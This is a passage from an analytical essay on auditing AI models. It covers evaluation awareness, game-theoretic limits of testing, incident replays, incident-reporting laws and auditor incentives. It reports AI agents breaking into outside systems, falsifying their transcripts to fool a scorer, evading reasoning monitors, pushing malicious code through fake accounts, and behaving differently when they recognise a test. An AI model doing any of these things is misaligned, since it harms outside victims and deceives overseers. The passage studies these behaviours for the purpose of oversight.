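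Random variation in a model's answers is the easiest of these problems to handle, because more runs average it out. Written instructions remain reusable, but the other software in a test can become unavailable. In AISI's simulations, other language models generated the replies from tools that Astra tried to use, and OpenAI used GPT-5.4 Thinking to judge some of Astra's reasoning. If a developer withdraws one of those supporting models, nobody can recreate the original conditions exactly, even if the audited model is still available. OpenAI warns that its graders, policies and datasets change, so readers generally shouldn't compare scores directly between system cards.

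The risk of this loss is usually steady, with some tools changing or disappearing each year. An auditor can slow this by storing copies of the software, and can often build a close substitute, but a changed score then becomes harder to interpret.

### Time, money and permission

Detecting a failure that occurs once in 100,000 runs takes about 300,000 runs. At $2 a run, that would cost $600,000, the top of Brundage and colleagues' estimate for an entire limited audit. Short questions cost far less per run, and long tasks in which a model uses tools can cost far more. Cost limits how much an auditor can learn this year, but it doesn't use up any evidence, because another auditor can do the remaining runs later if the model is still available.

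Testing time is scarcer before release. Apollo had three days to test a near-final version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and had fast access and visible reasoning for two of them. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on Astra four days after getting access. Once a model is public, anyone can keep testing the ordinary product, so a short deadline mostly affects whether the results can influence the release and whether auditors can examine versions that customers never see.

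The developer decides whether to give permission. Apollo wanted to know whether Astra recognised tests more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but it couldn't read Sol's reasoning and had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5.

Other evaluations rely on data that only the developer has. To predict how Astra would behave as a coding agent, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its employees' work, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had both Astra and Sol produce a new ending. A monitoring program flagged 34 of Astra's endings and 73 of Sol's as serious misbehaviour. Outsiders can't repeat this without the employees' conversations and files. If they built a similar test with 1,000 tasks of their own, they would expect about one serious flag for either model, which is too few to show a difference between the two.

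A steady risk of losing permission to audit would do limited damage, as with the risk of a model being withdrawn. But developers may be more likely to refuse access after a critical report. If auditors expect each adverse finding to make another audit less likely, until there is almost no chance of one, they face what Strulovici called asymptotic scarcity. A legal right of access would keep adverse findings from reducing the chance of a later audit.

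### Tests that the model recognises

Even when an evaluation can be repeated without being used up, every run can have the same error. One possible cause is evaluation awareness, an AI system's ability to tell that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour. Suppose a model fails 5% of the time when it takes a situation to be real and 0.2% of the time when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 95% of tests. Auditors will then measure a failure rate of about 0.44%, less than a tenth of the rate in ordinary use. Even 100,000 runs would only make that estimate more precise, without bringing it closer to 5%.

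If re-runs of an evaluation are all wrong in the same direction, their results will agree, as with repeated tests of the contaminated cotton swabs. Auditors will then receive Strulovici's rewards for agreeing on a false verdict.

#### How well models recognise tests

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in 12 models. They gave each model 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked it up to five yes-or-no questions about each. They report AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

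The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families the newest model tested scored highest. The most recent OpenAI model tested was GPT-5.4, so current models may well do better.

Measurements of a model's awareness that it is being tested also depend on how they are made. Li and colleagues found that questions that worked well for one model could be almost useless for another, and that 11% of the variation in scores for real-use records depended on which model had written the record. All the models they tested rated records written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like. The scores measure only whether a model can recognise a test when asked. A model that can do so may not consider whether it is being tested during an ordinary evaluation, or may not change its behaviour if it does.

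Auditors can look for unprompted awareness in a model's written reasoning. Apollo found it in 50.6% of Astra's runs at the highest setting for how long the model reasons. At Astra's second-highest setting, the rate was 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. Given these rates and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rate of misbehaviour it had seen wasn't substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment, meaning whether it reliably pursues what its developer intends. That conclusion applies to the 17 false labels in 10,000 runs.

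The trend has continued with GPT-6.2 Astra, which showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to the summary of OpenAI's November card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In some tests, the newer model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Auditors rely on the same kind of reading to detect evaluation awareness.

OpenAI uses the broader term "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario, such as how a grader will score the answer. It has seen metagaming increase in alignment tests, capability tests and games. OpenAI considers such reasoning useful to a model in many settings, so developers may find it hard to train away. OpenAI also says the reasoning may not remain readable. A fall in the measured rate could therefore mean that models had stopped thinking about tests, or that they still did so without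 writing it down.

Some evidence of unwritten awareness already exists. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) reports that Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Claude Mythos Preview model and found signs of unstated awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model stated its awareness in 0.8%. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) looked only at written text and found extremely low rates, which it treats as a lower bound because a model may not write down its awareness.

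#### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

The clearest evidence that thoughts about being tested affect a model's behavior comes from an experiment that Apollo ran with OpenAI on o3, an older model. The researchers edited the model's reasoning as it worked and counted how often it then took covert actions, such as hiding something from its user. Removing thoughts about being tested raised the rate from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting them lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, the difference is unlikely to be a coincidence.

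Studies that only observe models are weaker evidence. *SayDo* (2026) tested language models that control robots in simulated settings. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning showed awareness of being tested and in 39% of the others. Awareness may have made the model more careful, or the most obviously dangerous scenarios may be the easiest both to recognise as tests and to refuse. In one episode, the model wrote in its reasoning that the scene was a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be the correct response, but it then carried out the hazardous instruction.

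Knecht and colleagues (2026), however, found that reasoning models' statements about being tested made little difference to their behaviour, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), as summarised in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), raised and lowered models' awareness of being tested and found that the effects on safety varied in size and direction. Auditors therefore can't correct for awareness by adjusting every score by the same amount.

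Recognising a test can also make a model look less safe, because it may behave recklessly once it has worked out that nothing real is at stake. AISI saw Astra consider that its surroundings might be simulated, sometimes correctly identifying errors in the simulation, and doesn't yet know how far this influenced the attacks. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes a target is fake, the 60 attacks in 499 runs are much weaker evidence of what it would do to real companies. But a model that is reckless only in simulations can still do harm if it mistakes real systems for simulated ones, and in earlier incidents, other developers' models acted on real systems after wrongly concluding that parts of their surroundings were simulated.

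In its simulation of employees' tasks, OpenAI tried to separate better behaviour from better recognition of tests. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, against 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all tasks. Stated awareness therefore doesn't seem to explain Astra's better record in this test. Awareness that didn't appear in the reasoning still might, since OpenAI's check didn't exclude it.

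#### Why more tests may not help

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses game theory to analyse what passing a test proves about a system that may be acting strategically. In its example, a coding assistant takes 1,000 tests. If it produces no insecure code, the developer releases it and people use it 10,000 times. Before testing, there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, which here means that it favours insecure code once in use.

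Suppose first that a misaligned system produces insecure code 1% of the time in all circumstances. Its chance of passing all 1,000 tests is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000, so passing would be almost conclusive evidence of safety.

A strategic system would choose its rate of insecure code, p, to suit the tests. Suppose that it can't tell tests from real use, and that it gains one point for each piece of insecure code it produces after release and nothing otherwise. Its expected gain is:

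(1 − p)^1000 × p × 10,000

The first part is the system's chance of passing every test, and the rest is the expected amount of insecure code it produces if it passes. The best choice of p is 1/1,001. The system then has a 37% chance of passing and, if it does, produces insecure code about ten times. By Bayes' rule, a developer who sees it pass should lower the probability that it is misaligned from 50% to only about 27%.

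With 10,000 tests instead of 1,000, the best rate falls to about 1 in 10,000 and the chance of passing stays at 37%, so the extra tests don't make a misaligned system any easier to catch. But they reduce the expected harm from about ten pieces of insecure code to one.

The result is worse if the system can tell tests from real use. It can then behave well in every test and produce insecure code afterwards, so auditors learn nothing from the tests about its behaviour in use. If real use often contains an unmistakable sign that it is real, a strategic system can pass every test without recognising any of them, by behaving well whenever that sign is missing. Kovařík and colleagues show that adding more such tests makes no difference. An auditor would learn more from one test realistic enough to include the sign than from thousands without it.

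These models are deliberately simple, and current systems may not plan so consistently. But the argument doesn't require conscious planning. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment with self-copying computer programs in which researchers tried to remove the fast copiers by checking their speed at particular times. The programs evolved to copy quickly at all other times. Training an AI system against a fixed set of safety tests could produce a similar result without any intention to deceive.

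#### What deeper access would add

Apollo Research argues that auditors who can see only a model's inputs and outputs should always assume that the model is aware of being tested and that this affects the results. It wants auditors to be able to see the model's unedited reasoning and internal activity, test versions with fewer safeguards, and train the model further. If a developer can suppress this awareness during its own evaluations, Apollo wants outside auditors to have an equivalent tool.

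An auditor with such a tool could run the same test twice, once normally and once with the model's awareness of being tested suppressed, and compare the failure rates. Anthropic has done this with Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and saw some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved during tests as it did with real users. Because they had trained in the difference themselves, they could check whether the adjustment had removed it. An auditor of a commercial model has no known difference to check against, and the adjustment might also change behaviour unrelated to tests.

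Apollo carries out this kind of testing and would benefit from the access it asks for, but it couldn't have run the o3 experiment without being able to edit the model's reasoning. Without deeper access, an auditor may have to report that a good score is inconclusive. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* notes that one outside evaluator has already declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

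## What can still be learned after a deployment incident

A deployment incident, such as an AI system breaking into another company's computers, raises two questions that need different evidence. The first is what happened, including what the system did, whom it affected and what its developer knew. Unlike an evaluation, the incident cannot be repeated, so investigators have to answer this question from logs, messages, affected machines and people's memories, any of which can disappear. The second is how often the same model would act that way in a similar position. If the developer has saved the model and its context (the text it was working from when it acted), investigators can run the model again from that point as often as they like, which is called a replay.

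An accurate account of an incident may not show how a model usually behaves. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) described three cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during tests. In one, an unreleased research model identified its target as real and stopped. It was the newest of the three models involved, and Anthropic cited its behaviour as a reason for cautious optimism. By September, Anthropic had rerun the model from points in the same incident, and most of the time it continued the attack. The July account was accurate, but the model may only have stopped by luck.

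### What lasts and what doesn't

The main record of an incident is usually the transcript, which contains the model's actions, its written reasoning and the responses it received from other software.

| Evidence | Who usually holds it | How investigators can lose it | Can they gather it afresh? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts and messages between AI agents | The developer or tester | Deletion, overwriting, tampering, refusal of access | No, but many people can read the same copy |
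| Logs on the systems attacked | The victim | Routine deletion, often before the victim knows of the attack | No |
| What staff saw and knew | Employees | Fading memory, departures, confidentiality agreements | No |
| The model's behaviour from a saved context | Whoever has both the model and the context | Deletion of either one, or refusal of access | Yes |

Transcripts can be reread after an incident, and a second search can find what the first one missed. Anthropic based its July account on a search of 141,006 test runs. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR before METR's review began, it found a set that the search had overlooked. One transcript in the set recorded a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026.

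Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude read those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. This is encouraging, but a search with a 50% chance of missing each incident would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew about the four when it designed the search, and outsiders can't repeat it without the transcripts.

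The fourth discovery was possible because Anthropic still had a seven-month-old transcript. If it had deleted transcripts after six months, people might never have learned of the incident.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it attributed them mainly to the misconfigured test environment, since it had told the models they had no internet access. In September it also faulted the models for interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing and for pursuing their tasks recklessly. Anthropic conceded that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Without the saved transcripts and models, it probably would not have revised the July explanation.

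### Six days with OpenAI's records

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The forensic software company Elcomsoft recounts that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible or who was running it. Five days later, OpenAI said the agents were its own.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest outside account. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice because of gaps in the data. METR took no payment, although OpenAI covered the investigators' use of its models, worth about $400,000 at public prices.

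They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how OpenAI's test scored them.

To read all 70,000 messages in six working days, the three investigators would each have had to read one every seven seconds, without looking at the agents' much longer transcripts. They therefore relied on AI models for much of the reading, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the incident. One of these AI readers described a malicious and deceptive act too mildly. When the investigators asked a second to check, it suggested that the first may have overstated the problem. The investigators saw no sign that either was lying, but a consistent tendency to excuse such behaviour would affect everything the AI readers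 summarised.

The agents had also interfered with the evidence. *The Crowd in the Machine* by Simon (2026), a case study based on published accounts, explains that the agents expected an automated scorer to inspect their transcripts, so some tried to alter them. The scorer existed but didn't inspect the transcripts. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7% of the transcripts METR's team examined were falsified, which would be about 90 out of 1,300. That counts only the tampering the investigators detected. The messages an agent sent to others provide a partial check, because falsifying its own transcript wouldn't change the copies they had received.

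OpenAI also decided which events the investigators could examine, limiting them to the period of 7–13 July, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the full report. The investigators didn't cover earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or the company's response. They could therefore describe the attack on Hugging Face in detail, but not how long such behaviour had been going on or how OpenAI had dealt with it before.

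They also couldn't replay the attack with the main model that was involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use it. If OpenAI keeps the encrypted copy, someone may be able to test the model's tendencies later, but only with OpenAI's cooperation or a court order.

OpenAI could redact the investigators' report. The investigators stated that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers have to rely on their word for this, but OpenAI could have hidden an important redaction only if the investigators stayed silent or lied. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company also engaged outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings.

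Everyone else has to work from what these organisations chose to publish. Simon separates the agents' quoted words from the investigators' paraphrases, and both from his own interpretations. He treats the whole record as partial evidence that could be biased in either direction, because the full transcripts remain sealed.

He compares it with another incident, in which OpenAI agents left about 17,000 edits on a dormant German programming wiki. Outside researchers reconstructed much of it from the edits, which were public, so others could check the work. But the researchers couldn't determine whether the agents had been in training or under evaluation, because the wiki's records didn't include why OpenAI was running them.

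### Replaying an incident to test an explanation

A replay can help explain an event as well as measure a tendency. In the most serious of Anthropic's four cases, Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious software package on PyPI, a public site that supplies most Python software, and fifteen outside systems installed it. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, so an obvious explanation was that it had made an honest mistake.

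If that were the whole explanation, the model should have stopped attacking once it had good reason to think its target was real. Anthropic tested this by changing the evidence just before the model committed to the plan. When there were stronger signs that the target was real, the model acknowledged that it might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But it still acted outside its test environment in about 45% of replays, roughly the same as before.

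In replays where Anthropic told the model unambiguously that it was dealing with a live system on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to do so. A false belief may therefore have contributed to the attack, but the model needed far more evidence to give up its plan than to start it.

Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the individual responses the model had received during the incident, without the rest of the context. The copies judged 79% of these responses to be signs of a real system, but during the incident the model had clearly drawn that conclusion after only about 1% of its actions. So it could recognise the evidence but rarely did so while pursuing its task.

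Reminders about which systems the model was allowed to touch worked best when they were recent. The model stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder came immediately before its next step, in 40% when it had taken three steps since the reminder, and in none when there was no reminder. The point where investigators start a replay can therefore matter as much as which model they use.

Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check Anthropic's reading of what the model wrote. To repeat the experiments, they would also need the model with the same safeguards switched off. Anthropic's agreement with METR runs for at least eight weeks and lets employees share confidential information. It also covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic said in its July account that it and METR were discussing access to the models themselves. With all of this, METR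 could investigate Anthropic's incidents much more thoroughly than it could OpenAI's.

### The institute's replay of its own incident

AISI, the UK institute, had an incident in its testing between 25 and 28 July. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's finding that AI agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 of 122 attempts at two cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. With so few runs, Mythos 5's true rate under those conditions could plausibly be from 11% to 35%.

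In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press him to accept it. The attempt failed. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off.

The records in this case belonged to AISI, a government body, rather than to Anthropic, the model's developer. AISI shared them with Anthropic, and the two published separate analyses on 23 October. METR is receiving the transcripts for a third analysis. AISI had run the unsafe test and Anthropic had built the model, so each might have preferred to emphasise the other's part in the incident. Agreement between them is more persuasive than either account alone, although both used the same transcripts.

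*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's replay. During long tasks, a model's context fills up, so software periodically replaces it with a summary of the work so far. The researchers produced such a summary from the moment when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They added between 0 and 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. The model could then continue for up to 50 turns, while another AI model simulated the responses of outside systems so that nothing reached the internet.

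They ran this 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, or 225 times per model. In separate runs, they asked the model whether continuing would harm a real person. After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. It still continued the attack every time, even after all 16 clarifications. Twenty-five attacks in 25 runs would be unlikely if the model's true attack rate at that level were below about 89%.

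The researchers then added a section that explicitly told the model not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, which is consistent with a true rate of anywhere from 4% to 30%. Five other models also often continued even though they said, when asked, that it would harm real people, but Claude Opus 5.5 never did. This gap between what models said and what they did depended partly on the question. For some models, it became small or disappeared when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

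#### Why two tests gave such different rates

A replay that starts in the middle of an incident can measure what a model does from that point, but not how often the model would reach it. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of preparing an attack and, once it has done so, a 50% chance of carrying it out. The overall chance of an attack is 1%, but replays that start after the preparation would give a rate of 50%.

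Järviniemi and colleagues therefore also built 100 new scenarios and ran models through each of them several times. Anthropic had built its own replication of the earlier PyPI incident in September. The two organisations' results for the same models were very different:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code in AISI's scenarios | Took a severely harmful action in Anthropic's replication |
|---|---|---|
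| Mythos 5 | 60% | About 80% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | About 30% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | About 30% |

The tests used different situations and counted different actions, so both sets of figures could be right. Mythos 5 did worst of the three by a wide margin in both. But a developer could accurately report a rate of 1% for Opus 5 while an auditor reported 30%, also accurately. Readers learn little from a claim about a model's tendency unless they know how the situation arose, where the test began and what counted as harm.

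#### Better models, or better at recognising tests?

The newer Claude models behaved much better than Mythos 5 in AISI's scenarios. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether improved training or the models' awareness of being tested explains the difference.

Both explanations have some evidence. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. In AISI's replay of the incident, the models that considered this generally didn't attack. In support of the other explanation, Anthropic found in September that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a test it had kept separate from that training. The explanations can both be true, and repeating the tests while suppressing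 the newer models' awareness of being tested could help distinguish them.

GPT-6 Astra posed the opposite problem. In 89% of runs, it correctly stated that the responses it was receiving were fabricated, so Järviniemi and colleagues left the model out of their main analysis of the incident.

They nevertheless recommend that auditors take harmful behaviour seriously when a model says that its surroundings are simulated. In the July incident, Mythos 5 said that a real person was simulated. OpenAI has found similar statements in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where the work was real. If auditors excluded every run containing such a statement, they could miss the behaviour that led to the incident.

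### What the supplied context may leave out

The result of a replay depends on the context auditors are given. In AISI's tests, adding one section to the context cut Mythos 5's attacks from 25 in 25 runs to 3 in 25. A developer that secretly added such a section before handing over the context could make a model that almost always attacked look as if it rarely did. It could also delete an instruction that had encouraged the attack, and auditors would then blame the model for something its operator had requested. Auditors would not discover either change by repeating the replay.

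Honest investigators change the context too. The original summary described real people as "personas" and parts of the internet as simulated, and the researchers replaced these descriptions with neutral ones. This was a sensible way to test whether the model would attack without the misleading wording, but the result doesn't show how much that wording contributed to the original incident.

Investigators also have to simulate the outside world, because they can't let the model attack real people again. In the replay, another model makes up the outside responses, such as a maintainer replying or a website blocking the model. Investigators can run many versions to reduce the effect of any one made-up response, but they can't find out what would really have happened.

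Auditors can use replays to test a developer's explanation of an incident, but they need other evidence to establish that the transcript is complete, that no other agents were involved and that the developer has disclosed every similar incident.

### Victims as independent witnesses

When an AI system attacks someone outside its developer's control, the victim's computers may record it. Those records can contradict the developer's, and the developer can't delete them. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI said anything about it. Strulovici's impossibility result excludes later public revelation, and this disclosure comes close to one. Hiding an incident is riskier for a developer that expects victims to expose it.

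Like Strulovici's witnesses, victims receive evidence without having to search for it. His result on witnesses relies on their caring only about what people report, but a victim's payoff depends partly on the truth. A company that fails to find an intruder may lose more data, whatever it says publicly, so it has a reason to investigate even if nobody will check its report.

A company that has been attacked may prefer to tell the public that little was taken. Dubach, a technology writer, points out that finding no bulk extraction in the logs a company has reviewed doesn't prove that nothing left its systems. A victim also sees only its own side of an attack. For example, Hugging Face could detect an AI agent but couldn't identify the agent's developer.

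The victims of Anthropic's first three incidents didn't reveal them. Anthropic identified the incidents on 24 July and notified the three organisations three days later. The two it could reach hadn't noticed the activity, although the earliest attacks dated from April. PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package within about an hour, but no one publicly connected it with Claude until Anthropic did. A victim that doesn't know it has relevant evidence can't use it to expose anyone, and may delete its logs on schedule before finding out.

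The chance that an attack is exposed rises with the number of victims. If each victim independently has a 20% chance of noticing the attack and tracing it, the chance of exposure is 67% with five victims and 96% with fifteen. Similar companies often use similar security tools, though, so their chances of noticing aren't fully independent and the real increase would be smaller.

Many dangerous events have no outside victim. METR's investigation didn't cover the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI holds the main records of it. Incidents like this fit Strulovici's conditions best, because employees may be the only people who could reveal them.

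### What developers have to report and keep

Legislators have begun to require incident reports, but most of the rules do not cover the underlying evidence. The table shows the rules as of December 2026.

| Rule | Deadline for reporting | What developers have to keep | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Unredacted versions of the safety documents they publish, for five years | In force since January 2026 |
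| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Rules modelled on California's | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | Documentation of serious incidents, with no fixed period | In force since August 2025; the European Commission can enforce it since August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Incident documentation, for at least five years | Voluntary way to comply with the Act |

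Under SB 53, an incident report has to give the date of the incident, a short description, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. California exempts these reports from its public-records law. The state also has to give the public a way to report incidents, so a victim doesn't have to wait for the developer to file a report.

The definition of a "critical safety incident" is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. It covers theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside tests designed to provoke this and only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it could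 probably qualify only under the deception provision, on the grounds that the agents tampered with records. OpenAI would be the first to judge whether it did. AISI's incident would probably not qualify, because the attack failed and the model tried to deceive strangers rather than its developer.

The European code has a shorter deadline for cyberattacks. Its signatories should report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models within five days, a disruption of critical infrastructure within two, and a death within ten. Their reports should include the chain of events and an analysis of the causes, with the relevant inputs and outputs. They should update an unresolved report at least every four weeks and send a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. This would give a regulator much more to check than the short description California requires. But the Act's duties apply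 to models on the EU market, and it is less clear whether they cover a model that a developer uses only internally.

These deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident. Anthropic discovered its January incident in August, so any reporting deadline would have begun seven months after the attack. A developer that avoids looking for incidents may have nothing to report. The European code partly addresses this by asking signatories to watch for incidents, including in police and media reports.

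The largest gap is that none of these rules clearly requires a developer to preserve the exact model, full context and surrounding software needed to replay an incident, or to give them to an outside investigator. The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 came closer. It would have required developers to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, for as long as the model was in use and five years afterwards. Amendments then replaced most of the bill with wording close to California's, which contains no such requirement.

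The Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, require automatic logs to be kept for at least six months. Those rules don't cover general-purpose models under test, and six months would have been too short for Anthropic's January case anyway. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation.

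### What California's lawsuit could bring out

A court can compel a developer to hand over evidence that an invited investigator can only request. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*).

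What OpenAI knew beforehand is central to the case because it bears on foreseeability. The state can ask for records of previous incidents, staff warnings and decisions about safeguards, including material from before 7 July that METR's investigation left out. In American civil cases, each side can also question the other's witnesses under oath and demand documents from third parties such as Hugging Face. An employee who lies under oath risks prosecution, whereas a developer can face few consequences for a false report.

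A company that expects a suit must also preserve relevant records, and a judge can penalise it for deliberately destroying them. In some cases, the court may assume that the missing evidence was unfavourable to the company. Investigators in Strulovici's model have no such remedy for attrition, because nobody can tell whether evidence has disappeared or never existed. A court may have the same difficulty with a log that nobody knew about.

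California could ask for access to the encrypted model so that its experts could replay the attack. OpenAI might object that this would be dangerous or expose trade secrets, and a judge could refuse the request or impose strict conditions. If the judge allowed it, experts for both sides could run the same model from the same context and dispute each other's methods before the judge, who could demand more evidence.

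The public may see little of this. Courts often restrict access to trade secrets, and confidential communications with lawyers are usually exempt from disclosure. Documents that the parties exchange but never file with the court generally stay private. The case could take years, and a settlement could end it before anyone testifies at trial.

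## What makes auditors themselves report truthfully

Re-running an evaluation takes money and skill, and a result that contradicts a developer's claim may anger the developer. An auditor may therefore skip the work, or do it well and then soften the report. The public learns little from a repeatable test unless someone has a reason to repeat it and publish what they find.

### When the developer hires the auditor

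In most industries, the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, knew of no audit market that worked otherwise. Even without a bribe, an auditor in this position can be led to report too favourably, because it wants the next contract and a reputation for leniency attracts other clients. An auditor that already intends to write a favourable report can also save money by skipping the tests, which lets it undercut competitors that run them.

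Brundage and colleagues support a rule that an auditor's pay must not depend on its findings, but they don't think this is enough, since the auditor may still expect its findings to affect whether it gets future work or access. Other professions also limit the share of an auditor's annual fees that can come from one client, typically to 10% or 15%. That would be difficult in AI, which has few leading developers. If an auditor's only clients were the six companies that have pledged to hire one, and each paid the same amount, each would account for about 17% of its fees.

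Many people qualified to audit AI developers own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues propose barring lead auditors from directly holding shares in a company they audit, and requiring everyone else on the team to disclose theirs.

Someone other than the developer could pay for audits. Brundage and colleagues listed insurers, a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the industry, and businesses that use AI in high-stakes work. Insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk, so they have a reason to want accurate audits. But an insurer whose policy pays out at most $1 billion has little financial reason to care whether an accident would cost $2 billion or $200 billion. Brundage and colleagues recommended none of these alternatives because they found little evidence on how well they work. They wanted progress on the question by the end of 2026.

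### The dispute over today's evaluators

Charities fund much of the current testing of AI models. This makes evaluators less dependent on developers' fees, but they still need developers to give them access. Some critics within the AI safety community argue that this need for access makes evaluators subordinate to the companies they test, especially as staff move between the two. They add that people may be reassured when an evaluator with a reputation for independence says nothing about the gravest risks.

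Defenders reply that few people have the necessary expertise, so some movement of staff is unavoidable, as in financial regulation. They also argue that legislators can more easily require testing if organisations already know how to do it.

METR publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate even though Anthropic could veto the review, so evaluators that depend on a developer for access can still criticize it. But the public sees only the criticisms that evaluators publish and can't tell how many they dropped or toned down.

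Some assessors depend on developers less than others. In a forum post, Buck, who works at Redwood Research, distinguished producing new facts, for example by testing a model, from analysing existing evidence. Someone who tests unreleased models needs the developer's cooperation, while an analyst can often work from published documents. When a reader compared assessors' position with that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron, Buck replied that Redwood could survive losing its official relationships with developers.

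Buck uses the term "evidence-laundering", not as an insult, for reports whose conclusions rest on private facts that the reports leave out. Leaving them out protects trade secrets, but readers can't check the reasoning, and neither can other auditors without similar access.

Assessors also have to decide how to score a developer that refuses access. If they make their best guess, a developer with unexpectedly bad results gains by hiding them. If they assume the worst, their scores may be wrong, and the developer can use this to discredit them. Buck gives the example of AI Lab Watch, a website that initially rated Google poorly on security because the company had disclosed little. Some people at Google DeepMind said this made the site less credible. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors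 do. An auditor could state separately how much of a low score reflects missing evidence, so that readers don't mistake missing evidence for a fault the auditor found.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that a different arrangement can make auditors more truthful comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants have had to submit yearly audits since 1996. The plants hired their own auditors. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, when a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

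Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a new system over two years, 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 plants that they identified as eligible for these audits around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 at random for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

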